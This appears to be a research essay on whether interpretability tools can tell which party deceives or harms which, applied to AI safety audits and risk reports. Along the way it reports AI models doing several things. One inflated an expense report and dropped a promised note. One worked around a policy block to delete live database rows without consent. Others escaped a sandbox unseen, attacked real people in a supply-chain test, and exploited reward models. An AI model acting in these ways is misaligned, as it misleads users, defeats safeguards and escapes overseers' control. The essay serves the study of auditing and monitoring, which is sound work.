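Anthropic used feature screening again for Claude Opus 4.7, but its later cards have moved towards verbalisers. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, reports no SAE features in its section on the model's internals. As with Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 before it, a Claude model acted as investigator, reading the verbaliser's descriptions of a transcript and looking for anything that contradicted the visible reasoning or went beyond it.

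The screening for Mythos Preview could flag a transcript based on its features alone. The investigator for Opus 5 mostly received transcripts that behaviour monitors had already flagged, so it was better suited to explaining known problems than to finding problems in behaviour that looked harmless.

Sentences can name participants, which makes them easier to interpret than a list of features. But the examples still leave questions about who does what to whom:

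- Opus 5 was auditing expenses and noticed that two rules applied to one receipt, so that adding both charges would count it twice. In its visible reasoning, it decided to include both and add a note. The verbaliser meanwhile produced "the grader likely won't care", and the final report had the inflated total and no note. The task had not mentioned a grader, and the person a wrong total would mislead is whoever relied on the report.
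- The model could leave notes for its own future sessions, and the verbaliser described these as "self-preservation". Anthropic points out that the descriptions were in the third person and did not express a wish to survive. It does not regard the behaviour as concerning in itself.
- A policy block stopped the model from deleting rows in a live database. The model considered handing the job back to the user, but used a workaround instead. Just before it acted, the verbaliser's output suggested that it believed the user had approved. The user had not.

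Anthropic lists the last case under "fabricated" user consent, which would mean the model was making an excuse, but titles the example "hallucinated" user approval, which would mean the model was mistaken about what its user wanted. The descriptions identify the user as the one who supposedly consented, but they can't show which of these happened.

Anthropic has released several models since. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, from September, rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low", whereas Opus 5 had an overall alignment risk of "very low". In the card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic links its increased uncertainty to recent disclosures about how models behaved in cybersecurity tests. This evidence comes from the models' behavior rather than their features. The newest models, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, followed in November. According to Anthropic's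 *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), they are the same underlying model with different safeguards, so one study of its internals could inform the assessment of both.

### Evidence that outsiders can't rerun

OpenAI and Google have both published research on SAEs, but other large developers, including these two, do not appear to publish comparable case studies with their new models, showing which features were active when the model did something worrying. So it is hard to know whether Anthropic's models have unusual problems or Anthropic just reports more of what it finds. Anthropic expects that most of the issues its screening flagged are not unique to Mythos Preview.

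Outside testers have contributed to the cards mainly by studying behaviour. For Opus 4.6, for example, the UK AI Security Institute looked for sabotage of safety research in simulated tasks and found none. Apollo Research, another tester, gave no formal assessment because the model's output so often included remarks that it might be in a test.

Readers of the cards can check a feature's label against the example texts that Anthropic prints beside it, but they can't run new texts through the model and its SAE. A reader who suspects that the "holding back one's true thoughts" feature is also active when a user holds something back would have to ask Anthropic to test it.

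## Which methods recover the relation itself?

If a tool produced whole statements, such as "the assistant deceived the user", auditors would not have to infer roles from labels and token positions. Four kinds of method partly do this: probes that assemble facts, models that describe activations in sentences, graphs that link tokens, and dictionaries with built-in structure.

### Probes that assemble facts

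*Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes* (Feng, Russell and Steinhardt, 2024) presents a tool that reads a model's activations and outputs statements such as WorksAs(Greg, nurse). The tool relies on binding IDs, the tags that tie a person's name to facts about that person.

The tool first looks for concepts, using one probe for each of four categories: names, countries, occupations and foods. Each value, such as "Peru", has a direction, which is the average activation for that value minus the average for the whole category. At every token, each probe picks the value that matches best, or none if every match is too weak.

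The tool then has to work out which property belongs to whom, so it needs to know which directions in the activation hold the tags. To find them, the researchers used short texts like "John lives in Spain. Mary lives in Singapore." They moved the two names' tags to their midpoint and did the same with the countries' tags, so the model could only guess who lived where. They then nudged John's activation in a direction x and Spain's in a direction y, with opposite nudges for Mary and Singapore, and measured F(x, y), the average probability of a correct answer. Without nudges, F is about 0.5. It rises if x and y work as matching tags. The second derivatives

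H = ∂²F / ∂x∂y

show which pairs of directions restore the link. A matrix of second derivatives is called a Hessian, which gives the method its name. The activations have 5,120 dimensions, but swapping the contents of the 50 strongest directions between two people was enough to swap their countries.

To match a name with a property, the tool compares their coordinates in this small space:

d(s, t) = σ₁²s₁t₁ + σ₂²s₂t₂ + …

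Here s and t are the two tokens' coordinates, and each σ is the strength of a direction. Take the text "Greg is a nurse. Laura is a physicist," and suppose that there are only two directions, both with strength 1. Let Greg be at (1.0, 0.2), Laura at (−0.3, 0.9), "nurse" at (0.8, 0.1) and "physicist" at (−0.2, 1.0). The similarities are:

| | nurse | physicist |
|---|---|---|
| Greg | 0.82 | 0.00 |
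| Laura | −0.15 | 0.96 |

For each property, the tool picks the name with the highest similarity, so it outputs WorksAs(Greg, nurse) and WorksAs(Laura, physicist).

### Right facts behind wrong answers

Feng and colleagues tested the tool on Tulu-2-13b, a chat model with 13 billion parameters. Each text contained six facts about two people. They trained the probes only on texts written from a fixed template, then tested them on short stories with the same kinds of facts and on Spanish translations of the stories. For comparison, they asked the model about the facts directly.

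They then made the model answer wrongly. In one test, they put "Always answer the opposite" before the text. In another, they trained the model to give wrong answers about Spanish texts. The table shows how often all six statements were right and, in brackets, the overlap between the statements and the true facts. An overlap of 1 is perfect, and one wrong statement out of six lowers it to 0.71.

| Text | Propositional probes | The model's own answers |
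|---|---|---|
| Template | 97% (0.99) | 100% (1.00) |
| Story | 55% (0.90) | 93% (0.98) |
| Spanish story | 26% (0.78) | 40% (0.78) |
| Template, told to answer the opposite | 98% (0.99) | 7% (0.49) |
| Story, told to answer the opposite | 55% (0.90) | 4% (0.48) |
| Spanish story, told to answer the opposite | 24% (0.76) | 6% (0.51) |
| Spanish story, trained to answer wrongly | 9% (0.68) | 0% (0.00) |

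The overlap was about 0.3 when random directions replaced the binding directions, so the tool matched facts to people much better than guessing would. Many of its errors in Spanish came from the concept probes. For example, the food probe found the right set of foods in only 58% of the Spanish texts.

The results on wrong answers are the most useful for auditors because they show a model representing one thing while outputting another. But an auditor could have read all the facts in the text. Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, argues that a tool that reads activations can outperform someone reading the transcript only on questions that can't be settled from the transcript. Feng and colleagues did not test any such questions.

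### Why WorksAs is easier than Deceives

The tool has a closed list of three relations: LivesIn, WorksAs and LikesToEat. It infers the relation from the kind of attribute it finds and never reads it from the activations. If it finds an occupation, it outputs WorksAs, because no other relation on the list takes an occupation. This shortcut fails for "Greg deceived Laura" because both participants are people, and one could also have helped or hired the other.

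The matching formula is also limited because d(s, t) always equals d(t, s). It might show that Greg and Laura belong to the same event, but it can't show which of them was the deceiver.

One workaround would be to treat each role as a property. With probes for "deceiver" and "deceived", the tool could output HasRole(Greg, deceiver) and HasRole(Laura, deceived). This would work only if the model attached Greg's tag to something that marks him as the deceiver. Feng and colleagues mention that future work could add the binding of participants to roles.

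The tool also has trouble with more than two people. In a text about three, the similarities did not clearly separate the second person from the third, although swapping their tags still worked. A conversation with an assistant, a user and a client would already involve three. Because the tool always assigns a property to the best-matching name and cannot reject the match, it could well output WorksAs(Greg, nurse) for a text that says Greg is not a nurse. An auditor would need the tool to handle "the assistant did not deceive the user" correctly.

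### Models that answer questions about activations

A language model can also describe another model's activations in ordinary sentences, with no fixed list of relations. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained copies of four models to answer questions about the originals' activations. The oracle receives a prompt with a few placeholder tokens and a question, such as "Is this a positive sentiment?" At each placeholder, the researchers add an activation v from the original model to the oracle's own activation h, after scaling it to the same length:

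h′ = h + |h| · v / |v|

The training set had about a million examples of three types. In some, the oracle answered questions about the instructions a chatbot had received, such as what tone the chatbot was using. In others, it answered yes-or-no questions about texts, and in the rest, it predicted the words just before or after the activations.

The researchers tested the oracles on models that other researchers had trained to keep secrets. Some of these models give hints about a secret word but never say it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier tool that reads a model's internals. On models that follow a hidden instruction, the oracle scored 59%, compared with 52% for the best earlier tool of this kind.

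In another test, the researchers trained models on facts about 100 fictional people. They then gave an oracle the activations from a text containing only a person's name, and it had to state a fact such as the person's favourite food. Oracles for the open models were right about 14% of the time, and the one for Claude Haiku 3.5 was right 35% of the time. The scores may be low partly because the models had learned the facts weakly.

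These tests show that an oracle can extract information that isn't in the text. But Karvonen and colleagues report that it often gives wrong answers, and that it answers even when it has little evidence because it isn't trained to express uncertainty.

Another problem is that the auditor's question can supply the roles. A "yes" to "Is the assistant deceiving the user?" may mean only that the activation represents deception. An open question, such as "Who is deceiving whom?", supplies less information. But much of the oracle's training is about what an assistant does, so it may name the assistant as the deceiver by default. An auditor could check for this by asking the same question about both halves of a role-swapped pair, where an oracle that always named the assistant would be right exactly half the time.

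Even an oracle that passed this check might be relying only on the text. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) warns that an oracle can reconstruct the surrounding words from an activation and answer from those. If the text states who deceived whom, the oracle could answer correctly without revealing anything about how the model itself represents the event. A "no" is also inconclusive, because *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) describes fine-tuned oracles with blind spots for particular concepts.

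### Training a description to carry an activation

With an activation verbaliser, the auditor doesn't have to ask a question. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained verbalisers for several Claude models as half of a natural-language autoencoder. The verbaliser turns an activation h into a description z, and a second model, the reconstructor, tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training reduces the average of

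|h − R(z)|²

where R(z) is the rebuilt activation. The method resembles an SAE that uses sentences in place of a list of features.

Both halves start as copies of the model under study. At first, the verbaliser produces nonsense because it has never received an activation as input. The researchers therefore had Claude Opus 4.5 read text snippets and describe what a language model would be thinking about at the end of each. They trained both halves on these descriptions, then switched to reinforcement learning, which rewards the verbaliser for descriptions that lead to accurate reconstructions. A penalty keeps its language from drifting too far. The finished autoencoders recovered 60 to 80% of the variance in the activations.

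The strongest evidence that the descriptions reflect something in the model comes from experiments that use them to change the model's behaviour. In one, Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet, and the verbaliser's description suggested that it planned to rhyme with "rabbit". The researchers edited the description to be about a mouse, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the two outputs to the model's activation. The model then rhymed with "mouse" or "house" about half the time.

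In a second experiment, researchers asked the model for an odd number but revealed in its instructions that even numbers earned a reward. Changing "rewarded" to "penalised" in the description made the model give odd numbers more often. This is closer to a test of relations, because the edit keeps the topic the same and changes what happens to even numbers. But the behaviour was fragile, and the researchers could not reproduce it through the public version of the model.

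Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also returned to the Claude model that secretly exploits the mistakes of reward models. AI agents with a verbaliser could discover this objective without access to the training data, while SAEs did not reliably help. In a typical success, an agent got the model to put chocolate in a recipe, and the verbaliser's output described this as a known bias of reward models. The output thus connected the habit to the reason for it, which the feature lists did not do. The agents still had to work out the rest of the objective, and the verbaliser did not significantly increase the number of odd behaviours they found.

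The result also depended on the layer. Verbalisers trained on a later layer mentioned particular biases but not reward models.

### Does the subject of the sentence come from the activation?

A sentence such as "the assistant is misleading the grader" needs a subject and an object, even if the activation doesn't contain information about who is misleading whom. When that information is missing, the verbaliser may supply the most plausible answer.

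It certainly invents other details. *how robust are natural language autoencoders*, a post on the Alignment Forum, gives these rates for how often the claims of Anthropic's verbaliser for Opus 4.6 were true of the text:

| Type of claim | True |
|---|---|
| Theme, such as "this concerns Korean history" | 64% |
| Entity, such as the name of a king | 28% |
| Specific detail, such as a quotation | 24% |

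The participants in an event are entities, which the verbaliser gets wrong far more often than themes. But these error rates come from general documents, which can mention any of thousands of names. In a chat between a user and an assistant, the verbaliser has fewer names to choose from, so it should more often name parties who are actually in the chat, though it could still swap their roles.

Denamganaï came closest to testing this, on one publicly released autoencoder. The test used the reconstructor to measure which of two descriptions fitted an activation better. When the alternative described a different conversation, the right description fitted better in all 320 comparisons. When the alternative was the same description with one claim made false, the right description fitted better only 60.2% of the time. With 35 comparisons and a standard error of 6.7 points, that result could easily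 be chance. "The assistant misled the user" and "the user misled the assistant" also differ in a single claim, but Denamganaï did not test swapped roles.

It is easy to see why training might neglect roles. Suppose that an activation is g + r when the assistant deceives the user and g − r when the user deceives the assistant, where g holds everything the two cases share and is perpendicular to r. If the rest of the description is perfect, the reconstruction error is:

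| What the description conveys | Error |
|---|---|
| The right roles | 0 |
| No roles | \|r\|² |
| The wrong roles | 4\|r\|² |

If |r|² is 0.5% of the variance, reversing the roles reduces the variance explained by 2 percentage points. The finished autoencoders leave 20 to 40% of the variance unexplained, so training has larger errors to fix first. Denning and colleagues found that sentences with reversed roles had very similar activations, which suggests that r may well be small. The reconstructor could also learn to ignore the roles in the descriptions, and then getting them wrong would not increase the error.

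The Alignment Forum post shows that the wording of descriptions may matter little for reconstruction. Its researchers trained two autoencoders for Qwen2.5-7B, one starting from ordinary descriptions and the other from deliberately false ones. After training, the first recovered 70% of the variance and the second 68%, although 99.3% of the second one's claims were false. Even the ordinary autoencoder's share of true claims fell from 21% to 7.6% during reinforcement learning. Both autoencoders were small and had little training data, and Anthropic's was much more accurate, but the results show that good reconstruction does not guarantee true sentences.

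The two halves of an autoencoder might develop a private code, in which false wording carries real information. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) found such codes in an artificial setting where the right descriptions were known. The released autoencoders show less sign of them. When Denamganaï had another model reword the descriptions, the reconstructions hardly changed. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues got similar results with paraphrases and French translations.

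Claims about what a model believes are harder to check than claims about a text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that descriptions mentioned a test more often when the researchers made a situation look more like one. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) argues that this doesn't show the model believed it was being tested, because a state that represented only the artificial style of the prompt would produce the same result. By the same reasoning, "the assistant is hiding this from the user" might be the verbaliser's interpretation of a state that represents only secrecy.

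### Getting more reliable roles out of a verbaliser

Anthropic's researchers trust a verbaliser's claim more when it appears at several tokens, and their data support this for claims about the text. Repetition would be weaker evidence about who does what to whom if the verbaliser tended to name the assistant as the one acting, because the same mistake would then appear across tokens.

A verbaliser reads one activation, so the choice of token also matters. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) found that the final token does not hold a full record of the situation. When Llama-3.1-70B read about objects moving between boxes, probes on the last token could not consistently recover what was in every box. A verbaliser that reads the last token of a long transcript may likewise have no record of who did what earlier. Reading every token would take a lot of compute, because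 each description is about 500 tokens long. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call this impractical for transcripts of more than about 10,000 tokens.

A better approach might be to describe the difference between two activations. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) compares activations from a model that hides a secret word with those from the original version of the model, and recovers the word in most cases. An auditor could try this on two texts with the roles swapped. The shared concepts would largely cancel, leaving mostly the change in roles for the verbaliser to describe. However, the study's descriptions rarely mention what was subtracted, so the auditor might learn who the deceiver was in one text but not in the other.

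The editing method from the couplet experiment could test this more directly. The auditor would change "the assistant is misleading the user" to "the user is misleading the assistant", run both descriptions through the reconstructor, and add the difference between the two reconstructions to the model's activation. If the reconstructions were almost identical, the reconstructor would not be distinguishing the roles. If they differed and the model then changed its answer about who misled whom, the description would have captured something the model uses.

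No such test appears to have been published. New evaluations mostly test for properties of one person. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), for instance, tests whether descriptions reveal the native language of someone who wrote an essay in English.

### Graphs that link one token to another

Attribution graphs trace how features at some tokens influenced features at others. For example, a graph could show that features at "assistant" influenced features at "deceives". A list of the features at a single token does not include this link.

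In the version that Anthropic introduced in March 2025, the graphs did not show why an attention head reads some earlier tokens and not others, which may be most of the answer to a question about roles. A head selects which tokens to read and copies information from them. For a fixed selection, the copying is linear, so the contributions of different features add up and are simple to trace. The selection itself is not linear, so the researchers kept each head's attention pattern from the original run and traced only what the head copied. The graph could show that information went from "assistant" to "deceives", but not why the head had read "assistant" rather than "user".

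Later work at Anthropic added an explanation of the choice. Before a head decides where to read, it gives each earlier token a score, which depends on the activation x at the reading token and the activation y at the earlier one:

score = xᵀWy

where W is a fixed matrix for that head. If x is a sum of features with strengths aᵢ and directions uᵢ, and y is a sum with strengths bⱼ and directions vⱼ, the score splits into one term for each pair of features:

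score = Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢbⱼ(uᵢᵀWvⱼ)

An auditor can then compare the terms for "assistant" with those for "user". If the largest difference comes from pairing "verb in need of a subject" at the reading token with "subject of the sentence" at "assistant", the head probably picks out whoever did the deceiving. If the decisive feature at "assistant" is instead "most recent noun", the auditor can learn little about roles from the link.

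A link between two tokens doesn't show what role either one plays. A link from "assistant" to "deceives" could mean that the assistant is the deceiver, the deceived or just the nearest noun. To find out what an attention head does, researchers have to test it on many sentences, including passive ones, as Denning and colleagues did with BERT's heads. Prakash and colleagues' experiments on characters' beliefs are stronger evidence about how a model uses such links, because the researchers changed the activations instead of only observing attention.

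Researchers can also use attribution graphs to check the output of other tools. When Opus 4.6 misreported its software's result as 491, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues read the verbaliser's descriptions, then checked them against the attribution graph. The graph distinguished two possible sources for the number, which is similar to distinguishing two participants. It did not show whom the model expected to mislead, if anyone.

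### Dictionaries with links between concepts

Some researchers add structure to the dictionary itself. In *When Trees Are Not Enough*, Shen, Cai and colleagues (2026) introduce the Adaptive Graph SAE, which learns features together with a graph of how they relate. A specific feature can have several broader "parents". For example, "concealing a software error" might have the parents "concealment" and "software error".

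To accept a set of parents P for a feature c, the method requires, among other things, that the parents are nearly always active when c is:

Pr(all of P active | c active) ≥ a set threshold

The parents' combined contribution must also resemble that of c, and adding c must improve the reconstruction over the parents alone. The method then uses the links to guide further training and rebuilds the graph from the revised features. In an artificial test with known links, it recovered every set of parents exactly. Shen and colleagues report that, on activations from real language models, the links are more reliable than those from earlier methods and the features work better for steering.

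These links show that one concept is a kind of another, but not what one participant did to another. A feature for "the assistant deceives the user" might have the parents "assistant", "user" and "deception", and a feature for "the user deceives the assistant" would have the same ones. A set of parents has no order, so the graph would not distinguish the two events.

The graph could still help an auditor look for roles. Two features with identical parents but different directions must differ in something the parents don't cover, and that could be who does what to whom. An auditor could list such pairs and test them on role-swapped texts. This works only if the dictionary contains both features, and it often lacks features for rare combinations.

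### Dictionaries with a slot for each relation

In *AlignSAE*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2025) decide in advance what some features will represent. They first train an ordinary SAE, then continue training with labelled examples so that each relation on a fixed list gets its own feature, or slot. Thousands of other features remain free to represent everything else.

The researchers tested this on GPT-2, using questions about 1,000 invented people and six relations, such as birth city and university. When they switched off the slot for one relation and switched on the slot for another, the model gave the answer for the second relation 94.8% of the time. A second test used 20 relations, some of them between people, in questions like "Who is the classmate of the mentor of Barbara?" Swaps in this test succeeded about four times as often as with an ordinary SAE.

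In these experiments, a slot represents the type of relation, not the people in it. If the "mentor" slot is active, an auditor knows the model is dealing with mentoring but has to read the text to see who mentors whom. Yang and colleagues point out that the neat match between relations and slots comes from their training method and may not reflect how the model organises the information.

The method could still be adapted to roles. Researchers could reserve one slot for "the assistant deceives the user" and another for "the user deceives the assistant", and train both on role-swapped pairs. Rare combinations would not be a problem, because the researchers could write as many examples as they needed. But they would have to decide in advance which relations matter, and a slot trained on scripted lies might not respond to real ones.

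The training objective would also need to change. Yang and colleagues' method makes the slots compete, so that only the slot for the labelled relation should be active on each example. That suits a question about one fact, but in a conversation where the user deceives the assistant and the assistant then deceives a client, two slots should be active at once.

### The methods compared

None of these methods appears to have a published test on role-swapped cases of deception or harm. The last column shows the nearest thing.

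| Method | Output | Does it name roles? | Main validation | Tested on deception or harm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Propositional probes | Statements from a closed list, such as WorksAs(Greg, nurse) | Links a person to a property, but not two people to each other | Known facts in templates, stories and Spanish; swapped tags | Wrong answers caused by an instruction or by training |
| Activation oracles | Answers to an auditor's questions | Yes, but the question may supply them | Secret words, hidden instructions and facts learned in training | Models that keep secrets or give harmful advice |
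| Natural-language autoencoders | Free descriptions of one activation | Yes, but the verbaliser may invent them | Reconstruction, edited descriptions and checks against the text | A planted hidden objective and case studies from audits |
| Attribution graphs | Influences between features and tokens on one prompt | Only if the features or heads are specific to a role | Steering, and agreement with other tools | Single cases, such as the misreported 491 |
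| Attention analysis | Which tokens a head reads | Sometimes, if tests show that the head tracks a role | Sentences with known givers and recipients | No |
| Adaptive Graph SAE | Features with links to broader concepts | No | Artificial data with known links; steering | No |
| AlignSAE | One feature for each listed relation | No, only the type of relation | Swapped relations in GPT-2 | No |

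## How far do the gaps weaken a safety claim based on interpretability?

Missing role information ruins some safety claims and barely affects others. Suppose that an auditor has run an SAE on a coding assistant's transcripts and wants to make one of these claims:

| Claim | Example |
|---|---|
| A concept is active | A deception feature was active while the assistant wrote its report |
| A concept is absent | No deception feature was active in any transcript |
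| A named party has a named role | The assistant was deceiving its user |
| Changing a feature changes behaviour | When the auditor subtracted the deception feature, the assistant admitted its error |

A deception feature can be active no matter who is deceiving whom. The claim that it was active can therefore be true even when the roles are unknown, but readers can't conclude much from it without them. A wrong label does more damage because it makes the claim false. For example, the feature labeled as fraud in Claude Opus 4.5 may have tracked assumed identities instead.

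A role-blind feature is an advantage when the claim is that a behavior is absent. If a feature covered deception in every role and stayed inactive throughout a transcript, that would rule out deception by anyone, including the assistant. The audit could still miss deception, because the auditor may have read the wrong layer, skipped some transcripts or used a dictionary with no feature for the kind of deception that occurred.

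Such misses often share a cause. If a detector had an independent 10% chance of missing each lie, it would almost never miss 20 lies in a row. But if the dictionary has no feature for that kind of lie, the detector will miss all 20. The same problem can arise when a feature depends on who is lying. If the "deception" features that DeLeeuw and colleagues tested respond only to other people's deception, their inactivity doesn't rule out deception by the model itself.

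"The assistant was deceiving its user" is a claim about roles, so a feature list can support it only if the list includes a role-specific feature or the auditor gets the roles from the transcript. The auditor also has to show that the assistant meant to mislead. In the case of Claude Opus 4.6's misreported 491, for example, the roles were obvious, but Anthropic found no intent to deceive.

A steering result doesn't depend on roles either, because the auditor only measures whether the behaviour changes. Roles matter once the auditor tries to explain the result or turn it into a safeguard. Subtracting a general deception feature might make the assistant more honest, but might also make it worse at noticing when a user is lying. The usual problems with steering are more serious, though. For example, adding Anthropic's feature for risky code could have the same effect as subtracting it.

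### A worked example with invented numbers

All the numbers in this example are invented. Of 10,000 transcripts, 20 show the assistant deceiving its user. Another 480 involve deception in other roles, such as users who lie to the assistant or stories about con artists. A role-blind detector flags 90% of both groups and nothing else, which produces 18 correct alarms and 432 false ones. Its precision, the share of alarms that are correct, is

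18 / (18 + 432) = 4%

A more sensitive detector would not improve the precision. If it caught every case of deception, it would flag 500 transcripts, of which 20 would be relevant, which is still 4%.

Now suppose that a second check looks at who deceives whom in each flagged transcript. It keeps 90% of the correct alarms and 5% of the false ones, leaving about 16 correct and 22 false:

16.2 / (16.2 + 21.6) ≈ 43%

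The auditor now has 38 transcripts to read instead of 450, and nearly half of them are real cases.

However, the detector missed 2 of the 20 cases, and the second check only receives transcripts that the detector flagged. Even a perfect check on roles would find only 18 cases. The other 2 are among 9,550 unflagged transcripts, and an auditor who read 500 of those at random would have only about a 10% chance of finding at least one. The auditor needs a better first stage to fix this coverage problem.

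The example assumes that the detector works equally well for all roles. If its feature mostly tracks other people's deception, it might flag only 30% of the cases in which the assistant deceives its user, but 90% of the rest. It would produce 6 correct alarms and 432 false ones, and miss 14 cases. Like a detector that ignores roles, one that favours the wrong roles wastes the auditor's time on false alarms, but it can also miss most of the cases the auditor is looking for.

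Anthropic ran a two-stage search after Claude models broke into outside systems during cybersecurity tests. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the company first scanned about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed a model could have reached the internet, and found three incidents. It had overlooked another set of transcripts in which models also had internet access, and that set contained a fourth incident.

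The company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity. That is reassuring, but four known cases are a small test of how many incidents the search would miss. A search with a 50% chance of catching each incident would find all four one time in sixteen.

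The first scan missed the fourth incident because the transcript of that incident wasn't among those scanned. Better information about who had attacked whom would not have helped.

### What published risk reports ask of features

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Anthropic's risk reports are close to being safety cases. Its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview argues that a model causes harm only if it attempts something harmful and succeeds. To estimate the chance of an attempt, Anthropic uses its alignment audit, internal trial use, monitoring of training, experience with earlier models and tests of how well the model can act in secret.

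Features play a small part in this argument. Anthropic writes that it is "further reassured" by limited work on the internals of recent models. In an earlier risk report, it listed exploratory interpretability as one of several reasons to believe that a model could not undermine its own alignment assessment.

Yet the threat in these reports depends on who acts against whom. Anthropic asks whether a model might act against the organisation that uses it, for example by sabotaging safety research or planting code to help a future model, and excludes deliberate misuse by people. A sabotage feature could be active both when a model sabotages its developer's work and when a user asks for help sabotaging a competitor.

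It also matters who is harmed. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, adds two routes to harm beyond the six in the April report. In one, a model undermines research at other AI developers, and in the other it undermines decisions within major governments.

One of the August report's main claims is that severe, pervasive, unnoticed misalignment is "very unlikely". *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, an outside guide to the argument, points out that many of the claims rely on the lack of observed misbehaviour as evidence that there is none. This inference holds only if misbehaving models would leave signs that Anthropic could detect, so much of the argument depends on another claim, that the models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities.

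Missing roles do little to weaken these risk reports at present, because the reports rely so little on features. They would matter more if developers used features to make up for weaker behavioural evidence. Outsiders would also find it hard to check such an argument. METR, an independent evaluator, assessed the August argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they could not test a feature themselves, although they expect different terms for future reviews.

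### Could a complete list of features rule out deception?

Some researchers have hoped that auditors could list and label every feature in a model, check the list for anything dangerous, and declare the model safe if they found nothing. This would work only if the strong feature hypothesis is true, which holds that everything the model represents is a direction and that each direction has a single meaning people can name. There is good evidence for a weaker version, which holds only that many concepts are directions.

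Binding IDs count against the assumption about meanings, because they have no meaning that a labeller could name. The objection to the assumption about directions is that a system can act on a rule or a goal without storing it anywhere. Bacteria behave as if they were trying to leave as many descendants as possible, although nothing inside them represents that goal. Smith and colleagues' chess program is a similar case. Explanations in terms of features also have to stop somewhere, because if a model recognises deception with a deception feature, some other computation has to determine when that feature becomes active.

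A model might well never store the assistant's own role. When it writes the assistant's reply, it doesn't need to record that the assistant is speaking, because whatever it writes will be the assistant's words. To mislead a user, it might need to represent what the user believes and which answer would serve its goal, but not that the assistant is the one deceiving. In that case, even a complete and accurate list of its features would have no entry for "the assistant deceives the user".

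Defenders of feature-based audits can reply that they don't need the strong hypothesis, because an auditor can find a problem from a single feature that reveals it. They also have reasons to expect models to record some relations explicitly. An assistant that has to keep a false story consistent over a long conversation would benefit from a record of who knows what, and Prakash and colleagues found such records in a model reading simple stories.

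This is a good defence of using features to search for deception, but it does not justify claiming that deception is absent. That claim needs some reason to believe that every important kind of deception would show up in the features.

### When the model recognises a test

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has found that evidence from models' behaviour is getting weaker. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that in AISI's tests of unreleased models, many of the properties that let monitors catch AI agents misbehaving are weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected.

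One problem is that models suspect they are being tested. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes a test in which a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered this possibility in 96% of runs. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, adds that Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading its thoughts.

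The same news report describes tests in which models tried to escape from a simulated sandbox, an environment that restricts what they can do. A monitor checked their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded without setting off an alarm, compared with under 15% for earlier models. This excludes the 64% of runs in which Mythos 5.2 refused to try. AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially for misbehaviour that is hard to hide or requires long reasoning.

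If a model behaves well because it suspects a test, its good behaviour is weak evidence of how it will behave elsewhere. Features read during the same test have the same weakness. A model that is honest because it expects someone to be reading isn't lying, so a deception feature has no lie to detect, and its inactivity is little evidence of what the model would do if it thought nobody was watching.

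Internal evidence is more useful for detecting whether the model suspected a test. Anthropic had an AI investigator with interpretability tools review transcripts from its audit of Mythos 5.2, and a judge model scored each one from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the interpretability readings connected the model's awareness of a test to a specific choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of the transcripts scored at least 6, up from 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5. The 43% is lower than AISI's 96%, but AISI counted any run in which the model considered that it might be in a test, and the two organisations used different tests.

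As cheema objects, the 43% does not show how much the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or even whether it made the behaviour better or worse. Steering could help answer this. Researchers can subtract a direction for "this is a test", repeat the tests and see whether the model behaves worse. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) cites Anthropic's work on test awareness in a Claude Sonnet model, where simple steering worked better than complex methods.

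Researchers would also need to check whether this direction distinguishes testing from being tested. A coding assistant spends much of its time testing other people's software. If the direction covers both "I am testing something" and "someone is testing me", subtracting it could change the model's behaviour for reasons unrelated to being evaluated.

### The model's view of its victims

Even if auditors could reliably read roles from a model's activations, they would learn only how the model represents the situation, and that representation may be wrong. During one of AISI's cybersecurity tests in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack, which spreads malicious code through software that other people install. The targets were real people who had nothing to do with the test.

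Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the test in a simulation. The model often used invalid justifications to conclude that the people it was attacking were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when the researchers asked it directly, it said attacking would harm real people.

An internal reading of "the target is simulated" could therefore describe the model's reasoning accurately without excusing what it did. An auditor who asks a model who would be harmed may get the right answer without learning whether that answer influenced the model's actions. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when the model appears to believe it is in a simulation.

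### Why the gap may be modest in practice

Auditors use features largely to decide which transcripts to read. In the invented example, 1 in 500 transcripts was relevant overall, compared with 1 in 25 of those the role-blind detector flagged. The detector thus reduced the reading by more than 95%. Someone who reads the flagged transcripts can usually tell who did what.

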